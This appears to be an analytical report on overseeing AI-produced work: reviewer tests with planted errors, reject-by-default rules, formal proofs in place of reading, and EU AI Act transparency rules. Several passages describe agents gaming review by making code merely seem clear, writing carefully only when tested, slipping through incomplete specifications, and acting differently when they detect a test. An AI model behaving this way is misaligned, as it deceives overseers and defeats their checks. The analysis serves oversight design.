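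A measured test checks whether readers can find errors. The company makes 20 copies of the change with one planted error in each, and adds 20 unaltered copies so that readers can't pass by rejecting everything. A different reader reviews each copy for four hours, and the rule requires them to catch 80% of the errors. If they catch 9 of the 20, the agent has to rewrite the change. If readers of the new version catch 17, it appears to pass, but with only 20 errors the true detection rate could plausibly be from 62% to 97%.

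The test takes 160 hours of reading, eight times as long as reading the change once in full, so it would be practical only for a sample of changes. Testing one change in 50 would add about three hours per change on average. The company would have to choose the sample after the agent had submitted its work. Otherwise, the agent might write clearly only when it expected a test.

A developer testing its own agent has a reason to plant obvious errors, which is the easiest way to cheat on a measured test. Even an honest tester may plant errors that are easier to find than the agent's own, as Roytburg and colleagues found for one model. Reusing errors from past incidents would help. A fixed pass mark may also fail inherently complex work, however clearly the agent writes it. The company could instead compare the change with the clearest version anyone has produced.

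Under the strictest rule, rejection by default, the reviewer approves only what she can follow. She can follow at most 1,200 lines in four hours, so she rejects the 6,000-line change. To see the drawbacks of such a rule, suppose the agent submits 100 changes of various sizes, 80 sound and 20 flawed.

| Rule | Sound changes approved | Flawed changes approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 72 | 12 |
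| Rejection by default | 24 | 1 |

The strict rule stops 11 flawed changes but loses 48 sound ones. If a sound change is worth $10,000, the rule pays for itself only when an approved flaw costs more than about $44,000. The rule's cost depends on why the rejected work was hard to follow. If the agent could rewrite 28 of the 56 rejected sound changes clearly, without getting any more flawed ones approved, the break-even cost of a flaw would drop to about $18,000.

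An agent can game this rule by making code feel clear, for instance with short functions and reassuring names. A reviewer with a deadline may also say she follows code when she doesn't. Only the measured test directly checks whether readers can tell sound work from unsound work. The other rules rely on things that usually accompany that ability, so a company that uses them could occasionally run the measured test to check whether they work.

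### Checking a proof instead of reading the work

For some work, nobody needs to read the artifact. In formal verification, people read a specification, which states precisely what the work must achieve, and a program checks a proof that the work achieves it. The proof can be long and tangled, because the checker examines every step and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argues that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense in a proof, since the checker will force it to try again. In the approval model, the detection rate for violations of the specification is close to 100% however complex the work is, so the producer gains nothing by making the work more complex.

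The specification can be far shorter than the proof. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of 13 million lines that Claude wrote in 11 days.

Few programs come with such a short statement of what they should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports on a way to derive one from tests that already exist. Many open-source libraries have fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some of the possible inputs, while a proof can cover all of them up to a set size. Anthropic and its partner Theorem worked in three steps:

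1. They compiled each library and its fuzz test into a single program for RISC-V, a type of processor.
2. They specified that for any input under 64 MB, the program must exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check built into the code).
3. Claude wrote a proof in the proof language Rocq, and Rocq's core program checked it.

Anthropic used Claude to produce no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz-test entry points across 123 libraries in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, some of which appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzz tests are unlikely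 to try. Claude patched bugs as it worked, so some of the proofs apply to repaired versions of the code.

### What moves into the specification

These proofs guarantee only what their specifications state. They assume that the program runs as a single thread, with a fixed amount of memory, on a processor and operating system that behave as the model describes. They don't cover faulty hardware or code the program loads while running. Some of these limits will probably loosen. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a similar proof of a complete program for x86 processors, which are much more common than RISC-V.

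A more serious gap comes from the fuzz tests. *Pre-QED* (2026) points out that each one uses a library in a single way, so the proof can hold while the library still has bugs. Suppose an image library's fuzz test always opens one image, reads it and closes it. The proof would not rule out a crash when a program opens two images at once. *Pre-QED* replaces the fuzz tests for 29 libraries with specifications meant to cover every legal use. The researchers checked the specifications by hand, since no proof can establish which uses ought to be legal.

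A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. Billing software that charges every customer twice would satisfy a no-crash specification. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, meaning behavior that conflicts with the software's implicit rules. They rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools look for. To prove that the billing change has no logic bugs, someone would have to write down the rules, such as "the amount charged equals the sum of the items on the bill" or "no customer pays twice for the same month".

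For some software, the rules it must follow already exist. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, meets the published standard. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and a proof that this interpreter follows the rules of the standard one. Researchers then compared the two interpreters on more than 1.7 million random programs. The results matched for 99.95% of them, and the differences were known edge cases.

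When nobody has written the rules, the hard part is checking the specification rather than the code. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes a range of specifications, from tests that cover only a few cases to complete descriptions of what a program should do. More complete specifications catch more errors but take longer to read. An AI system that also writes the specification could get approval for one that looks adequate but omits an important rule.

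People may not notice the omission. Programmers judge formal statements about code badly and with too much confidence, according to *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026). Even experts can need several attempts, as the physicists who reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof did. The system in *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) proves that C libraries meet their requirements, but people still have to judge whether the formal statements match what the requirements mean. The researchers estimate that this takes between ten minutes and eight hours per case.

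One remedy is to test the specification itself. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) turns AI-written specifications into programs and runs them on cases that people devised to break real solutions. For the billing software, a reviewer could take 50 old bills she knows are right, alter 50 others to make them wrong, and check whether the specification accepts the first set and rejects the second. This is a measured test like the one for code, but the specification is much shorter than the code.

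The proof also has to be about the software that people will run. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how an engineer at Anthropic had Claude translate a software toolkit into a formal model and reason about it. They count the resulting 16 sets of fixes as a real success, but stress that the exercise doesn't show the toolkit is correct, because a proof about a model can miss whatever the model leaves out. The proofs for the 123 libraries avoid this problem because they are about the compiled program itself. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, complains that people mean many different things when they call a system formally verified. A rule that accepts proofs in place of reading should therefore require the producer to state which property it has proved, for which inputs and under which assumptions.

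Much of the work people want from AI has no specification, because nobody can write down in advance what makes a medical recommendation wise, a legal argument fair or a research plan promising. But parts of such work can be specified. For example, a program can check that every quotation in a legal argument appears in the source, which would have caught some of the invented evidence in Wen and colleagues' experiment. A person still has to judge whether the quotations support the argument.

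### What current rules and principles ask

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities has a companion report on AI agents, which lists legibility as one of ten principles for managing their risks. Under this principle, developers should explain an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning in terms reviewers can understand, instead of only logging what the agent did. Companies that deploy agents should also decide which important decisions to flag to users as the agent makes them.

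This principle concerns whether people can understand how an agent reached a decision, so it is closer to what Kirchner and colleagues call explainability. It names several readers, including outsiders whom the agent's decisions affect, but sets no time limit, test or penalty. One proposal it describes, the Minimal Explanation Packet, would combine a summary of the agent's plan with records of each tool's inputs and outputs. An agent could write a misleading summary, but the tool records would be hard to falsify if a separate system kept them.

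The companion report also describes some commitments by developers. A group of major Chinese developers has promised to show users an agent's full chain of actions and alert them to critical operations. Anthropic's framework for trustworthy agents calls for legibility in an agent's tools and working environment as well as in the model's reasoning. As the companion report describes them, neither commitment specifies how readable the reasoning has to be or how to measure it. Readable reasoning can also mislead, since research by Anthropic suggests that what a model writes doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

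Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding, requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organizations that deploy them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them, including by stopping them and by disregarding or reversing their output. Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can at each decision. In terms of the five choices, the two articles identify readers but don't specify how much time they should have or how to test them.

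The EU postponed these requirements in 2026. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows a published standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements, so a standard could naturally specify a time limit or a test with planted errors. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes mostly provided more time.

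### Rules about models and rules about outputs

The AI Act regulates AI systems, while the four rules for the billing change apply to a piece of work. A model can satisfy one kind of rule and fail the other. For example, it might reason in clear English and then produce a 6,000-line change that nobody has time to review, or reason in unreadable shorthand and produce a program with a valid proof.

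An overseer can apply a rule about outputs without knowing how the model works, or even whether a person or a model did the work. The rule also leaves the model free to reason in whatever way works best, which may reduce the legibility tax. But someone has to check every output, or at least a random sample. A rule about models takes less work to enforce because a developer can test a model once before releasing it. The result may become out of date when the developer updates the model, though, and it may be misleading if the model can tell a test from ordinary use.

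Rules about outputs also assume that someone can check an output before it does harm. A company can hold a code change for a week, but an agent that answers customers or trades shares acts before anyone can review what it does. For such agents, the company has to rely on what it knows about the model, limit what the agent can do, or require approval for the few actions that are hard to undo.

### The case for judging results instead

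Overseers might do better to judge the work by what it does and ignore how it reads, as doctors did when they prescribed aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. For the billing change, the company could run the new code alongside the old for a month and compare the bills before switching over. Nobody would have to read 6,000 lines, and the agent would gain nothing by making them confusing.

Judging results works best when they arrive soon, are easy to measure, and don't depend on rare events or on someone trying to cause harm. If a fault affects one bill in 10,000, it should show up about five times among 50,000 bills, and the chance of missing it is less than 1%. If it affects one bill in a million, the chance of missing it is about 95%. A fault that occurs only on February 29 would not show up in most months, and a security hole might not show up until an attacker looked for it.

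In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) argues that disclosure helps when a system is hard to understand only because its owner keeps it secret. For example, some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its method is a trade secret, but anyone with statistical training and access could assess it. Disclosure helps much less when a model is more capable than its overseers or behaves differently when it detects a test. Rost compares six ways of governing AI and offers this pattern as a hypothesis, because he rated all six himself and the most capable systems also had some of the weakest institutions.

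One of the six is the US Food and Drug Administration, which had authorized more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. Manufacturers have to provide evidence that a device is safe and effective, and the agency can order recalls if problems emerge later. Rost rates its accountability as strong. This example only partly supports judging AI by its results, because most of these devices do one narrow task and reviewers can still assess how they perform. None of them used generative AI. A model that behaves differently during tests would also undermine evidence based on results, so dropping the legibility requirement doesn't avoid that problem.

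Strict legibility rules can also block valuable work. A rule that people must be able to follow every proof would reject the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, along with anything mathematicians might learn from it. The billing example suggests rejecting illegible work by default only when a mistake would cost several times what sound work is worth, or couldn't be undone. For a report that only a few employees use, an explanation and a comparison of results would probably be enough.

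Relying on results can also weaken overseers' skills over time. Mitchell and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Engineers who only compare bills may gradually lose their knowledge of the billing code, which one of them will have to read when a fault gets through.
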